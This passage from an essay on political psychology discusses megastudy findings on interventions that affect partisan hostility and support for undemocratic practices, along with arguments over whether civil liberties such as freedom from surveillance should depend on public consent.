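Four interventions increased support for undemocratic practices, and three of those had reduced hostility. This fits the earlier trust game experiments, in which warmer feelings didn't make people defend democratic norms. Academics had not foreseen this difference between the two outcomes. *Megastudy Identifying Successful Interventions to Strengthen Americans’ Democratic Attitudes* (Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues, 2022), an early draft, reports that they gave an average intervention a 47% chance of reducing hostility and a 42% chance of reducing support for undemocratic practices.

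Correcting people's beliefs about their opponents was the most effective way to reduce support for undemocratic practices. Participants guessed how many people in the other party supported undemocratic actions and then saw the true figure, which was quite low. A similar message about surveillance could cite PRRI's finding that 65% of Republicans opposed a database of protesters. Videos of countries where democracy had collapsed also reduced support for undemocratic practices, but they raised support for partisan violence by 2.3 points, mainly among the most conservative Republicans.

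Two other interventions resemble the exercises on imagining another position. In one, participants answered political questions as if they had been born into different circumstances, which lowered hostility by 1.8 points but didn't significantly reduce support for undemocratic practices. In the other, participants read that their own party would dominate politics for the foreseeable future. This was one of the four interventions that increased support for undemocratic practices, as the game would lead us to expect of people who don't think they will lose power. This evidence is only suggestive, because Voelkel and colleagues found that different political groups drove the increases for different interventions.

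Most of the gains faded within two weeks, when the effects on support for undemocratic practices had shrunk to 7% of their original size and the effects on hostility to 32%. The study's definition of undemocratic practices includes violations of civil liberties, but its published example is about refusing to accept election results, and surveillance was not a separate outcome.

### Whether rights should wait on consent

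A civil libertarian could reject the search for rules that keep public support. Rights exist partly to protect people whom the majority dislikes, and a right that lasts only while the public approves of it doesn't protect them. In 1943 the US Supreme Court ruled that schools couldn't force children to salute the flag, and Justice Robert Jackson wrote of fundamental rights that "they depend on the outcome of no elections." On this view, the government shouldn't scan a small group's rallies even if 90% of both parties would accept it.

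This seems right as a claim about what governments ought to do, and it is a good reason not to treat worst-case support as a test of justice. But courts and legislatures need public backing to put it into practice. Elected presidents and senators choose federal judges, and most limits on plate readers and facial recognition are ordinary laws or city rules, which the next majority can repeal. The Supreme Court upheld compulsory flag salutes in 1940, and in 1944 it upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, a popular policy.

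People who can separate whether a policy is desirable from whether it is legitimate could accept a judge's ruling in favour of a group they would rather see watched. In *Exploring Citizen Assessments of Unilateral Executive Authority*, Braman ran the same experiment on students and on people recruited online. Participants read an article about a proposed presidential action, and versions of the article differed in the issue, what experts thought about the president's constitutional authority and how much of the public supported the action. Participants judged the action's desirability differently from its legitimacy. The experiment was about presidential power, though, and partisans may find the two questions harder to separate when the issue is whether to watch their opponents.
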